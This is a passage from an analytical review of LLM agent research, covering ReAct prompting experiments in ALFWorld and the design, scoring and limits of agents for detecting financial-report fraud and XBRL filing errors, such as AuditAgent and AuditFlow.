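| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7 | 17.9 | 5.2 | 39.5 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 23.3 | 16.6 | 0 | 50 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.7 | 20 | 3.3 | 53.3 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 60 | 6.6 | 43.3 | 50 |

When both examples in the prompt were of another type, every model scored below 7%. One matching example prevented this collapse, although GPT-3.5-Instruct still lost most of its score. Putting the guidance at the start of the prompt did not help much. With that prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo still dropped from 46.6% to 10.4% when neither example matched.

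The synonym result is unreliable because the substitution also changed letters inside other words. In the printed prompt, replacing "pen" with "ballpointpen" turned "open" into "oballpointpen" in the example of opening the refrigerator, and replacing "pot" with "saucepan" turned "potatoes" into "saucepanatoes". These garbled words, rather than the synonyms, may have caused the model's failures.

### Whether the examples supply the strategy

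The collapse suggests an argument that matters well beyond household games:

1. With the same model and tools, success depends on having examples of the same type as the task.
2. What a matching example provides, and another example lacks, is the strategy for that type of task.
3. A person chose the examples and wrote the thoughts in them.
4. So that person supplied the strategy, and the model mostly copied it.

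The audit equivalent would be an agent that can vouch a sale after reading two worked examples of vouching but cannot look for unbilled shipments.

The experiments support premise 1 for these five models in this game, and premise 3 is true of the original prompts. Premise 2 is weak because the prompt did not list the game's valid commands, so a model could learn them only from the examples. When the researchers swapped both examples, heating tasks came with examples of putting an object somewhere, which do not require the heat command. Tasks that involved putting an object somewhere came with examples of examining one under a lamp, which do not require the put command.

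In the pencil task, with both examples swapped, the agent found the pencil, carried it from shelf to shelf and decided that there was nowhere to put it. Its plan was sensible, and it may have lacked only the right words for the last step.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-Instruct examples of putting away one object and asked it to put away two. Both tasks use the same commands, and the second only requires the agent to repeat the procedure. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. This is better evidence that the model was copying a procedure it could not extend, but it comes from one model and one pair of tasks.

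The results with examples that leave out searching point the other way for some models. These examples don't show where to look, which is the part of an example closest to domain strategy. Without it, three models scored 7 to 13 points lower, but both versions of GPT-4 roughly doubled their scores, so GPT-4 did not need a demonstration of searching.

So the conclusion holds in a weaker form. These models needed something that the prompt's writer supplied, and at least for GPT-3.5-Instruct this included part of the strategy. The experiments do not separate the strategy from the vocabulary well enough to show how much of each the models needed.

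### Instructions in place of examples

Engineers building an agent for the chipmaker Infineon found that it did not need examples from its own field, although one might expect it to if examples carry the strategy. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes this ReAct agent, which helps engineers investigate why a chip failed. It can search records of past investigations, an internal wiki and other sources.

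In early tests the prompt included sample ReAct loops. The models often copied irrelevant details from these samples, such as the identification numbers of old jobs, into new investigations. Clear instructions with background on the field worked better. Dobrovsky and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, and they used Mixtral and Llama 3, which are now old.

Even without examples, some prompts still contained domain strategy written by people. One version first sorted each question by what the engineer wanted. For a question about root causes, it then told the agent to gather information, form hypotheses, gather more information if it was unsure, and only then recommend a next step. All the best-performing configurations included this sorting step. The evidence is thin, though. It rests on 15 questions with Mixtral as the judge, and the researchers warn that in their initial experiments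 the choice of question affected the scores more than the configuration did.

### Failures that reasoning introduces

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) returned to ALFWorld with newer models and a single worked example. They compared four agents on the same 134 games: one without thoughts, one that planned only at the start, a ReAct agent, and one using their own method, ReflAct.

| Model | No thoughts | One plan at the start | ReAct | ReflAct |
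|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 30.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |

Thoughts helped every model here, which contradicts the 2025 baseline for GPT-4. One plan at the start did at least as well as thoughts throughout, consistent with the earlier work on placement. But in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 27.5% of tasks with ReAct and 14.7% with a single plan. GPT-4o's 85.1% confirms that its earlier zero was a formatting problem.

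ReAct helped on average, but with thoughts, both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B failed some tasks that they completed without them. In one ReAct run, the agent was looking for a bar of soap. It took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and then decided to search the same cabinet again, which led to a loop. In a ScienceWorld run, the agent saw some lead in a cup and set off for the furnace as if it had picked the lead up.

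A false thought does damage because the model relies on it when choosing its next action. Kim and colleagues measured the entropy of that choice, which is lower when the model puts more of its probability on a single action. Thoughts reduced the average entropy for Llama 3.1 8B from 1.23 to 0.30. In the paper's examples, a wrong thought made a wrong action more likely.

ReflAct instructs the agent to describe its current state in relation to the goal instead of planning its next actions. For example, the agent might say that it is at the cabinet, holding nothing, and still needs the soap. This doubled the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the content of thoughts hardly matters. The comparison is flawed because the worked example for ReflAct has a reflection before every action, while the one for ReAct has three thoughts for six actions. Still, agents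 that stated only their position or their goal did worse than ReAct, so extra writing alone probably does not explain the gain.

In *Focused ReAct*, an earlier repair, Li, Xu and Chen (2024) dealt with loops more directly. They restated the question at every step and, as soon as the agent repeated an action, told it to answer with the information it had. On 150 HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 14% to 23.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 22% to 26% for Phi-3.5-mini and from 2% to 12.6% for Gemma 2 2B. They did not test the two changes separately. Forcing an answer also relies on the agent having found enough information before it repeats an action. In an audit, a repeated search may mean that the evidence is missing, and a forced answer would hide this.

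### The 2024 findings and the models of 2026

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) is the closest recent test of the first two questions. Its agent has to archive the unlocked log files in a small simulated file system and leave the locked ones alone. Every so often, a background job switches a file's lock and reports which file it switched, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history.

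When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule. When it reasoned before each action, the figure was between 1.4% and 2.3%, whether or not the harness deleted its earlier reasoning. The newer Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern.

Mouseli and Moayedi also ran a test close to the placebo test on 400 saved decisions, and found that the reduction in violations in this task depended on the content of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut its violation rate from 49% to 6%. The rate was 47% when a row of dots of the same length replaced the reasoning, and 82% when the replacement was reasoning the model had written for a different episode, though on only 28 attempts.

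Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement with the 2024 results. Bhambri and colleagues note that they could move the guidance to the start only because ALFWorld does not change on its own. A plan written at the start cannot anticipate a lock that switches later. Audit work partly resembles both tasks, because the files mostly stay the same while an agent reads them, but what the agent knows about each sale changes with every document.

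Reasoning can still cause failures in newer agents, as *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) shows. In one case, an agent miscalculated an answer in its reasoning when it should have run code. In another, the agent concluded that an online document was inaccessible and never searched for it.

The finding about examples is harder to apply to current agents, because many current prompts contain no examples. The ALFWorld prompts in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) and *HiPER* (2026) describe the format and list the available actions at every turn. The list provides the vocabulary that the 2024 models could get only from examples. Format can still be an obstacle. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 have no ReAct scores for ALFWorld because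 they kept repeating malformed commands. A large Qwen3 model completed 61% of the games with ReAct, and between 89% and 97% with three other agent designs.

When prompts include examples, the examples seem to matter less than they used to. *DETOUR* (2026), a benchmark in which one agent questions another to find an answer, tested different examples in the prompt. Examples with more mentions of the second agent tended to help, but the gains were modest and not always statistically significant. This is a much milder test than swapping the task type, and nobody appears to have directly repeated the 2024 swap on the leading models of 2026.

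Developers now put many of the examples into training instead of the prompt. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained its models on a large collection of successful runs that alternate thoughts, actions and observations, covering conversation, reasoning, programming and office work. A model trained this way does not need a demonstration of the loop in its prompt, but whether it has also learned where an auditor should look depends on what those runs contained.

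## AuditAgent and the search for fraud in Chinese company reports

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AuditAgent* that ReAct, Search-o1 and similar methods often lack the reasoning strategies needed to find fraud whose traces are scattered over several years of company reports. They built a system, also called AuditAgent, around such strategies and compared it with a general-purpose agent on real cases from China.

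The general-purpose agent found far fewer of the frauds than AuditAgent. It also did worse than the same language model without search, which read as much of the reports as fitted in its context window and then answered. AuditAgent did only slightly better than the model without search.

### The cases and the task

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) supervises China's stock markets and publishes documents about the companies it punishes. Bai and colleagues compiled 1,570 fraud cases that the CSRC disclosed over a decade into a dataset called FinFraud-Real. A language model went through each case description and extracted the false reports, a summary of each fraudulent activity and the facts that the regulator had verified. Three experts independently checked a random tenth of the cases.

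The researchers downloaded the reports from official disclosure sites. They kept the financial statements, the managers' discussion of the results, and the notes, in which a company breaks down and explains individual balances. For each false report, they added the reports from the two preceding periods so that the system could compare figures over time. If the 2022 annual report was false, for example, they added the 2022 half-year report and the 2021 annual report.

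Most earlier fraud detectors only classify companies as fraudulent or honest, so an auditor who gets a warning still has to work out what is wrong. In FinFraud-Real, the system has to return a list of suspected frauds, called issues, each with the reports involved, a short description and supporting evidence from the reports.

A system might have to find a fraud like this invented one. Suppose a company records 100 million yuan of fictitious sales. If the customers never seem to pay, their debts accumulate in accounts receivable and attract questions. The company can record the debts as paid, but then its books show 100 million yuan that isn't in its bank account. To remove the imaginary cash from its books, it records a payment of 100 million yuan to a builder for a new factory. The amount is now recorded under construction in progress, the account for unfinished buildings and equipment.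 When the factory is supposedly complete, the company moves the amount to fixed assets and writes it off at, say, 5 million yuan a year for 20 years.

Each report might look normal by itself, but a reader who compared several might notice that the company keeps spending on a factory that never seems to produce anything.

AuditAgent can't vouch a sale, because it has no bank statements, invoices or bills of lading, and everything it reads comes from the company under suspicion. An auditor can use contradictions in the reports to decide where to test, but they rarely prove fraud. The CSRC's investigators could also draw on other records, so some of the facts they verified may have left no trace in the reports. The highest achievable score is therefore probably well below 100%, and Bai and colleagues don't report how human auditors score on the same task.

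### Learning which accounts to suspect

AuditAgent starts from a risk prior, which it learns from past CSRC cases. The data form a table X with a row for each case and a column for each account, such as inventory or goodwill. The entry X_ih is 1 if case i involved account h, and 0 if it did not. Each account has a base tendency to be involved in fraud, θ_h, and each pair of accounts has a link, W_hj. The probability that case i involves account h is

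p(X_ih = 1) = σ(θ_h + Σ_{j≠h} W_hj X_ij), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose construction in progress has θ = −1. If the case involves none of the accounts linked to it, its probability is σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If the case involves fixed assets, and the link between the two accounts is W = 1.5, the probability rises to σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. A second involved account with an equally strong link would raise it to σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and one with a negative link would lower it.

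Bai and colleagues fit the model by looking for values of θ and W that make the observed cases likely. An exact calculation would have to sum over all 2^70 (about 10^21) combinations of the 70 accounts that a case could involve. They instead use a pseudo-likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of the individual accounts, each calculated as if the others were already known.

Seventy accounts also have 2,415 possible links, and some pairs will occur together by chance. The model therefore starts from the assumption that every θ and W is probably near zero. In mathematical terms, each has a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance 1/α for the θs and 1/β for the Ws. The fitting method, variational inference, then looks for a new distribution q that maximises

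L = E_q[log p(X | θ, W)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) − KL(q(W) ‖ p(W)).

The first term is higher when the values explain the cases well. The two KL terms are penalties that grow as q moves away from the starting assumption. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, moving the centre of a link to μ adds a penalty of μ²/2. The penalty is 1.125 for a link of 1.5 but only 0.125 for a link of 0.5, so a strong link needs strong support in the data. The result is an average value for every θ and W, with a measure of its uncertainty.

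In the fitted prior, current and non-current assets are the main targets of fraud. Among the narrower categories, accounts receivable and goodwill stand out. Goodwill arises when a company buys another for more than the value of its identifiable assets, and its value depends on forecasts that managers can manipulate. Construction in progress and fixed assets form one of the strongest pairs, as the example of the invented factory suggests.

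The table contains only fraud cases, so the prior estimates how likely an account is to be involved if there is a fraud. It can't be used to determine whether a company has committed one. The prior also reflects which frauds the CSRC caught. If investigators habitually start with receivables, that account will appear often in the data even if frauds involving other accounts are just as common.

From these results, Bai and colleagues chose 15 of the 60 to 80 accounts in a typical set of statements for close attention. They give no formula for turning θ and W into a ranking. They also describe a single list for all companies, which is cruder than an auditor's assessment of risk. An auditor would drop goodwill from the list for a company that had never bought another, and would worry more about inventory at a fish farm than at a software firm.

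### From 15 accounts to a list of issues

AuditAgent next collects the passages about those accounts. It splits each report by heading, so the note on receivables, for example, becomes one chunk. A language model writes alternative search terms for every account, such as "provision for inventory depreciation" and "inventory impairment loss" for inventory.

The system then runs two kinds of search. A keyword search finds chunks that contain the terms themselves. The other search uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and compares the embedding a of the query with the embedding b of each chunk:

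cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. This search can find a sentence about unsold goods losing value even if the sentence never mentions "inventory", but the keyword search is better at distinguishing accounts with similar meanings. Chunks from the notes get priority.

The last stage uses language models in several roles, which the researchers call experts:

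1. Single-document experts look for contradictions within one report, such as revenue and cash flow that do not fit together.
2. Account experts each follow one account from period to period and describe suspicious changes.
3. A cross-document expert reads the account experts' findings and looks for connections between accounts.
4. A final expert merges all of this, combines overlapping warnings, settles contradictions and writes up the issues with their evidence.

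In the factory example, one account expert might report a sudden fall in construction in progress, and another might report a matching jump in fixed assets. The cross-document expert could connect the two, and the final expert could link them to sales that brought in no lasting cash.

With three reports, 15 accounts and one call per expert, this takes 3 + 15 + 1 + 1 = 20 calls to the model. The researchers set the order in advance, so the model does not decide which account to examine next or whether it has enough evidence to stop. This makes AuditAgent closer to a fixed procedure than to a ReAct-style agent, and much of its domain strategy is written into the program around the model.

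### How the scoring works

Bai and colleagues measure recall at two levels. Issue-level recall, R_I, is the share of a case's true issues that match at least one issue on the system's list, averaged over all N cases:

R_I = (1/N) Σ_i (matched issues in case i / true issues in case i)

Evidence-level recall, R_E, also takes account of the supporting facts. For each true issue s, let r_s be the share of the regulator's facts that the system found, counting zero if it missed the issue altogether. With S_i as the set of true issues in case i,

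R_E = (1/N) Σ_i (1/|S_i|) Σ_{s∈S_i} r_s.

Suppose a case has two true issues: fictitious sales, with three verified facts, and a concealed loan, with two. A system that describes the fictitious sales, finds two of the three facts and misses the loan gets an issue recall of 50% and an evidence recall of (2/3 + 0)/2, or 33%. If it also raised eight false suspicions, both scores would stay the same.

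The researchers deliberately favoured recall. They argue that auditors often cannot identify every risk, so a broad set of warnings can help uncover hidden fraud even if some are false.

### The results

The table gives both kinds of recall as percentages. In the single pass, the model read as much of the reports as would fit and then answered. The general-purpose agent chose what to search for.

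| Model | Issue recall: single pass | Issue recall: general-purpose agent | Issue recall: AuditAgent | Evidence recall: single pass | Evidence recall: general-purpose agent | Evidence recall: AuditAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.52 | 8.11 | 19.68 | 9.52 | 5.47 | 12.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.71 | 13.25 | 26.62 | 17.99 | 10.28 | 21.34 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 21.94 | 11.17 | 23.87 | 17.84 | 10.69 | 18.87 |
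| QwQ-32B | 23.63 | 12.42 | 26.46 | 18.80 | 11.03 | 22.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.20 | 16.53 | 28.91 | 20.72 | 12.74 | 23.29 |

With DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five models, AuditAgent's issue recall was about 75% higher in relative terms than the general-purpose agent's. Bai and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but the general-purpose agent is a weak baseline, since it found only about half to two thirds as many issues as a single pass with the same model. With DeepSeek-R1, AuditAgent's recall was only 2.7 points higher than that of the single pass.

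The agent's deficit is probably not due to chance, because it is close to ten points or more for every model. AuditAgent's smaller lead is less secure. If the test used all 1,570 cases and scores varied as much as possible between cases, the 95% margin on the 2.7-point difference would be about three points either way. The real margin should be narrower because both methods read the same cases. All five models also improved, by between 1.9 and 2.8 points. The lead is therefore probably real but small.

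The choice of model made a bigger difference. In the single pass, replacing Qwen2.5-32B with DeepSeek-R1 raised issue recall by 8.7 points. DeepSeek-R1 in a single pass also beat AuditAgent running on Qwen2.5-32B or on DianJin-R1-32B, a model specialised in finance.

DianJin, the finance model, beat Qwen2.5-32B, a general model of the same size, by 4.2 points when both ran inside AuditAgent. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model of the same size, did better still, so DianJin's advantage over Qwen2.5-32B may owe more to training in reasoning than to training in finance. In the researchers' case studies, reasoning models were also much better at connecting scattered clues.

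Bai and colleagues divided the test cases into five groups by report length. The recall of the single pass fell as the reports got longer, as expected when the ends of the reports are cut off. AuditAgent and the general-purpose agent had roughly steady recall, with AuditAgent's the highest in every group. Part of its lead over the single pass therefore comes from handling long documents. The gap might be narrower with a model that can fit all the reports without truncation.

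The most informative test added the risk prior to the single pass. DeepSeek-R1 received material on only the 15 selected accounts, with no experts to divide up the work. Issue recall improved by 5.4% and evidence recall by 6.2%. These must be relative gains, because an extra 5.4 points would have put the single pass above the complete AuditAgent system. Given the scores in the table, the gains are about 1.4 and 1.3 points, or half of AuditAgent's lead over the single pass.

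This comes close to a clean test of whether domain strategy improves results with the same model and the same tools. It involves no agent, and the model makes one pass in both cases. But 15 accounts also take up less room than 70, so the model loses less text to truncation and has less irrelevant material to read. Bai and colleagues don't report a control with 15 accounts picked at random, or with the 15 largest, which would show how much of the gain comes from knowing where fraud occurs.

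### Why the general-purpose agent found so little

The researchers suggest a possible explanation, which is that a language model that plans its own search tends to follow a few common paths that do not match where fraud usually occurs. The searches then bring in irrelevant text that interferes with the model's reasoning. AuditAgent avoids this by using the prior to choose where to search before the model reads anything.

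The AuditAgent paper illustrates the point with a fraud involving construction in progress. The general-purpose agent searched receivables and inventory, while AuditAgent examined construction in progress and found the suspicious pattern. The example fits only part of the explanation. Receivables and inventory are both on the prior's list of 15 accounts, and receivables are among the most common targets of fraud. The general-purpose agent therefore started in sensible places but checked too few. Instructing it to keep searching might have helped as much as giving it better information about which accounts were risky.

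The scores give some support to the idea that the agent struggled to find the right place. Dividing evidence recall by issue recall gives the average share of the evidence that a system found for the issues it correctly named.

| Model | Single pass | General-purpose agent | AuditAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54% | 67% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 81% | 96% | 79% |
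| QwQ-32B | 80% | 89% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 77% | 81% |

With four of the five models, the agent documented the issues it found more fully than the single pass did, and with three it also did better than AuditAgent. This suggests that the agent was good at collecting evidence once it had found the right issue. However, it may have found mainly the easy issues, which may also be the easiest to document.

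The agent's recall may also have been low because it stopped after a handful of searches, or because its search tool was worse than AuditAgent's, which combines keywords and embeddings. It may also have reported fewer suspicions per company, which would lower its recall even if each suspicion was more likely to be right. Bai and colleagues do not say how many searches the agent made, what search software it used or how many suspicions it reported.

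Two further experiments could separate these possibilities. One is to count how often the agent searched each account across all the cases and compare the counts with the prior, since a single example cannot establish a general mismatch. The other is to give the agent the list of 15 accounts, AuditAgent's search tool and the same number of model calls, all of which differ in the current comparison. If the agent's issue recall then rose from 16.5% to about 29%, the missing strategy, tools and budget would together explain the gap, and removing them one at a time would show which mattered.

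### Whether the verdict extends to ReAct

Bai and colleagues mention ReAct when they criticise general-purpose agents, but the only agent they name as a baseline is Search-o1. ReAct and Search-o1 are related but distinct methods, and *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training agents, lists them separately. The verdict on ReAct is therefore an inference.

It is a reasonable one, because in both methods the model decides what to look for and neither has a step specific to fraud. But Search-o1 gives the model short extracts instead of full documents, which could matter here. A construction balance of 100 million yuan may look harmless in one year's report and suspicious only when compared with the next year's. An extract written before the agent knows this might omit the figure. A plain ReAct agent would keep the original passage in its context, though long reports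 would fill that context sooner.

Letting models search at will may also work badly on company reports, at least when the models haven't been trained to search. Li and colleagues found this with programming problems.

Reinforcement learning can provide such training. StepSearch, one of the systems that *RE-Searcher* (2025) reviews, rewards the model for each productive step in its search. Such rewards could in principle teach an agent to check the construction-in-progress account after finding nothing in receivables and inventory, but the training questions would have to come from auditing.

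### False alarms and honest companies

Bai and colleagues conclude that AuditAgent improves both recall and precision, the share of its fraud findings that are correct. They report no precision figures, so readers cannot check that part of the claim.

The omission matters because AuditAgent's design encourages long lists of suspicions. It examines 15 accounts for every company, and each examination can produce a suspicion. Suppose a company has two true issues. An agent that reports three suspicions, one of them correct, has 50% recall and raises two false alarms. An agent that reports 15, two of them correct, has 100% recall and raises 13 false alarms. An auditor might prefer the longer list if there is a week to check it, but the shorter one if there is only an afternoon.

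A system could score some points without reading the reports by listing the 15 most common kinds of fraud for every company. Some of them would match, since the prior measures how common each kind is. Evidence recall partly guards against this, because a generic accusation would not contain the facts of the case. Still, scoring such a list the same way would show how much of AuditAgent's issue recall comes from reading the reports.

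FinFraud-Real also contains only companies found to have committed fraud, and the system receives the reports that the regulator found to be false. In practice, a user would first have to work out which companies and years to examine. By the end of April 2024, 5,354 companies listed in mainland China had published annual reports for 2023, according to 环球网's *证监会发布2023年上市公司年度财务报告会计监管报告*, a Chinese news article. Auditors gave 209 of them, about 4%, something other than a standard clean opinion.

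The CSRC made 592 punishment decisions in 2024 for market offences in general, according to Xinhua's *China's securities regulator reaffirms zero-tolerance towards illegal market operations* (2025). Even if each had concerned false accounts at a different listed company, about nine in ten listed companies would have been unaffected. A system that raised five suspicions per company would produce nearly 27,000 a year, most of them about companies the regulator never punished. AuditAgent's scores don't measure how many suspicions it would raise about an honest company.

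### The prior, the judges and the age of the models

A fair test of a risk prior uses cases that were not used to fit it. Bai and colleagues fitted AuditAgent's risk prior on historical CSRC cases and also tested the system on CSRC cases, but they do not describe a split between the two sets. If the sets overlap, AuditAgent had an advantage that the other methods lacked.

The advantage would probably be modest, because the prior mainly gives the search a list of 15 accounts. That list cannot store the details of 1,570 cases and would change little if half the cases were missing. A more serious concern is that fraudsters may move to other accounts as regulators learn their methods, so a better test would fit the prior on older cases and use only later ones for scoring.

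The models' training data may also have included some of the answers, because the CSRC's documents are public. A model trained on them could link a company's name to what the company did. This would raise the scores of all three methods, and there is no obvious way to tell by how much.

Matching issues also leaves room for judgment. A true issue counts as found if the system's description is "semantically equivalent" to the regulator's, but the researchers do not say whether people or a language model decided this. If the regulator found that a company had invented sales to three named customers, and the system wrote that the company's revenue looked too high, only a lenient judge would count the issue as found. Leniency would most help methods that produce long lists of vague suspicions, so it could affect the methods' ranking as well as their scores.

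All five models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may plan their searches better or need no truncation, and either change could alter the ranking. The underlying task has remained hard, though. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) found that strong models had limited ability on fraud from enforcement cases.

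## Checking company filings with rules the agent can run

AuditAgent looks for fraud that no formula defines. Other errors in company reports break a written rule, so an ordinary program can find them without a language model. When researchers tested agents on these errors, the scores depended heavily on whether the agent applied the rule itself or called a program to apply it.

### A total and its parts

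Listed companies in the United States file their reports in XBRL, a format that computers can read. The company tags each number with an accounting concept, a period, a unit and, where relevant, a breakdown such as a region. Most concepts come from a published dictionary, the US-GAAP taxonomy. The filing also contains linkbases, files that record how the concepts are related. The calculation linkbase lists the parts of each total and gives each part a weight.

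Suppose a company files these numbers:

| Concept | Value on 31 December | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $110 million | |
| Current assets | $70 million | +1 |
| Non-current assets | $50 million | +1 |

The expected value of the total is the weighted sum of its parts:

v_exp = Σ w_i v_i = (1 × 70) + (1 × 50) = 120

An agent can check a reported total by multiplying each part by its weight and adding the results. A part that reduces the total has a weight of −1, as when gross profit equals revenue minus the cost of sales. If two parts give a total of $120 million but the company reported $110 million, the filing contradicts itself. The check proves that the three numbers cannot all be right, but it does not show which one is wrong, because the total should be $120 million only if both parts are correct.

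The Data Quality Committee of XBRL US, a standards organisation, publishes automatic rules for checking company filings. One rule compares totals with their parts. Another flags improper negative values. For example, a company that spent $3 million on equipment should report a positive number under "payments to acquire equipment", because the concept already means that money went out. A third checks that breakdowns, such as revenue by region, add up to the total.

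### Models that read the filing as text

In *FINAUDITING*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from the committee's error messages. They collected 4,545 messages about 372 companies, kept the nine most common types of error and made 1,102 test cases, which average over 33,000 tokens. They tested 13 models, giving each the relevant part of the filing as text and no tools.

| Task | Cases | What the model had to do | Best result |
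|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic matching | 330 | List the concepts that the company had used wrongly | DeepSeek-V3 named at least one in its first 20 answers in 12.4% of cases |
| Relationship extraction | 440 | Say which of three structural errors affected two given concepts | GPT-4o was right in 91.8% of cases |
| Mathematical reasoning | 332 | Give the reported value and the value it should have been | Fin-o1-14B was right in 13.9% of cases |

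The high score on relationships is less impressive than it looks because the model was told that an error existed and which two concepts it involved, and was given definitions of the three possible answers. Even so, most models almost never identified one of the three, an invalid combination of a breakdown and a category.

In the mathematical task, most models found the reported value more often than they calculated the correct one. Fin-o1-14B, a model trained for finance, gave about 71% of its answers in the wrong format, but almost half of the rest were correct. All models had to answer within 512 tokens, which may have cut off those that reason at length before answering.

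Newer models have done little better on the mathematical task when they also work from text. In a 2026 test on 1,000 cases collected in the same way, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.8%.

Tools helped much more. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 67 cases of the same type, with tools for fetching reported numbers, following the calculation links and looking up concepts. The agent still had to work out which numbers to combine and how. A plain ReAct agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 got both the reported and the expected value right in 49.8% of cases, and only the reported value right in another 47.8%. The best of 30 combinations of model and agent program, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 54.7%, only about three cases more.

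The choice of agent program could greatly affect the score, although none of the programs was specific to finance. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the ReAct agent scored 15.9% and OpenClaw scored 46.8%. The ReAct agent submitted an invalid answer or none in 59.2% of cases. A specialised agent compared only with this ReAct agent could therefore score 30 points higher just by submitting valid answers.

### AuditFlow's environment

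Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *AUDITFLOW*, moved the calculation itself out of the model. Their system, AuditFlow, works as follows:

1. Before any model runs, ordinary code turns the taxonomy and the filing into two linked networks. One contains the accounting concepts and the relations between them. The other contains the company's numbers, with their periods, units and breakdowns.
2. An agent receives a concept and a period to check. It can call up to 17 tools, which do things like define a concept, fetch a number, list the parts of a total or compare a number with earlier periods.
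3. Three of the tools are checkers, one for each of the three rules above. The calculation checker computes v_exp and reports a violation if it differs from the reported value by more than 0.01. The model decides what to check but does not do the arithmetic.
4. Two agents examine each case in separate ReAct loops of up to 20 steps. The compliance agent starts from the rules, and the forensic agent starts from the company's numbers. The harness rejects a report if the agent has not run all three checkers, unless the agent has used up its steps.
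5. If the agents disagree, a third agent without tools reads both reports and suggests what to look at again. This can happen up to three times.
6. A formula combines the two reports into a verdict.

The formula turns each report into three weights that add up to 1: v for a violation, c for a consistent filing and u for unresolved. A report of a wrong total or sign gets v = 0.95 and u = 0.05. A report of a wrong breakdown, which is often ambiguous, gets v = 0.70 and u = 0.30. A report that finds the number and no violation gets c = 0.85 and u = 0.15. The combined weight for a violation is

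v = v₁v₂ + v₁u₂ + u₁v₂,

and c has the same form. The system then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose one agent reports a wrong total and the other finds nothing. Before rescaling, v is 0.95 × 0.15 ≈ 0.14 and c is 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.04, so the system reports a violation. If the first agent had reported a wrong breakdown instead, v would be about 0.11 and c about 0.26, so the system would report the filing as consistent.

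If both agents report the same wrong total, v rises to 0.9975. That overstates the evidence, because both agents ran the same checker on the same filing. Their agreement is weak support, like a match between a client's sales journal and the client's own receipts report.

The calculation checker also skips a total if one of its parts is missing from the filing, and it may still return "ok". It has no separate result for a total it could not check, which would matter to an auditor.

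### Whether the agents or the checkers did the work

AuditFlow tested its system on 1,000 known violations. An answer counts as correct only if both the reported and the expected value are right. The table gives the percentage correct for three of the six models.

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the filing, no tools | 7.8 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
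| The complete filing, no tools | 1.7 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Retrieved network around the concept, no tools | 46.8 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| Herculean's agent set-up | 65.9 | 66.2 | 37.7 |
| One ReAct-style agent with AuditFlow's tools | 68.6 | 69.1 | 66.3 |
| AuditFlow | 87.7 | 84.0 | 78.0 |

A simple program that ran the three checkers without a language model scored 86.7%. AuditFlow with Sonnet solved ten more of the 1,000 cases than the program, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AuditFlow with GPT-6.1 Sol solved 27 fewer cases than the program, and AuditFlow with Qwen3.6-27B solved 87 fewer.

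The agents had little to add because each case already named the concept and the period. In a real filing with thousands of numbers, a program could run the checkers on all of them, so even finding violations of these rules may not need an agent.

In an earlier experiment with GPT-5.5, AuditFlow solved 55 of 67 cases with the checkers and only 12 without them. Some of that drop came from the form of the answers, since more than a third were invalid without the checkers.

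The most puzzling result is that the single ReAct-style agent, which had the same checkers, scored about 18 points lower than the program that simply ran them. About a fifth of the agent's answers failed the format check, compared with 4.5% of the program's. The program would not leave out a bracket, so its failures were probably missing values, and many of the agent's may have been too.

AuditFlow's two main agents also run in ReAct loops, so ReAct itself is not the explanation. Wang and colleagues tested each agent alone on 300 of the cases. With Sonnet, the compliance agent scored 88.3%, almost the same as the full system's 88.7%, while the forensic agent scored 69.7%. So one agent was enough if it started from the rules. Forcing the agents to run the checkers was not decisive either, since the full system lost 3.3 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and nothing with Sonnet when that requirement was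 removed.

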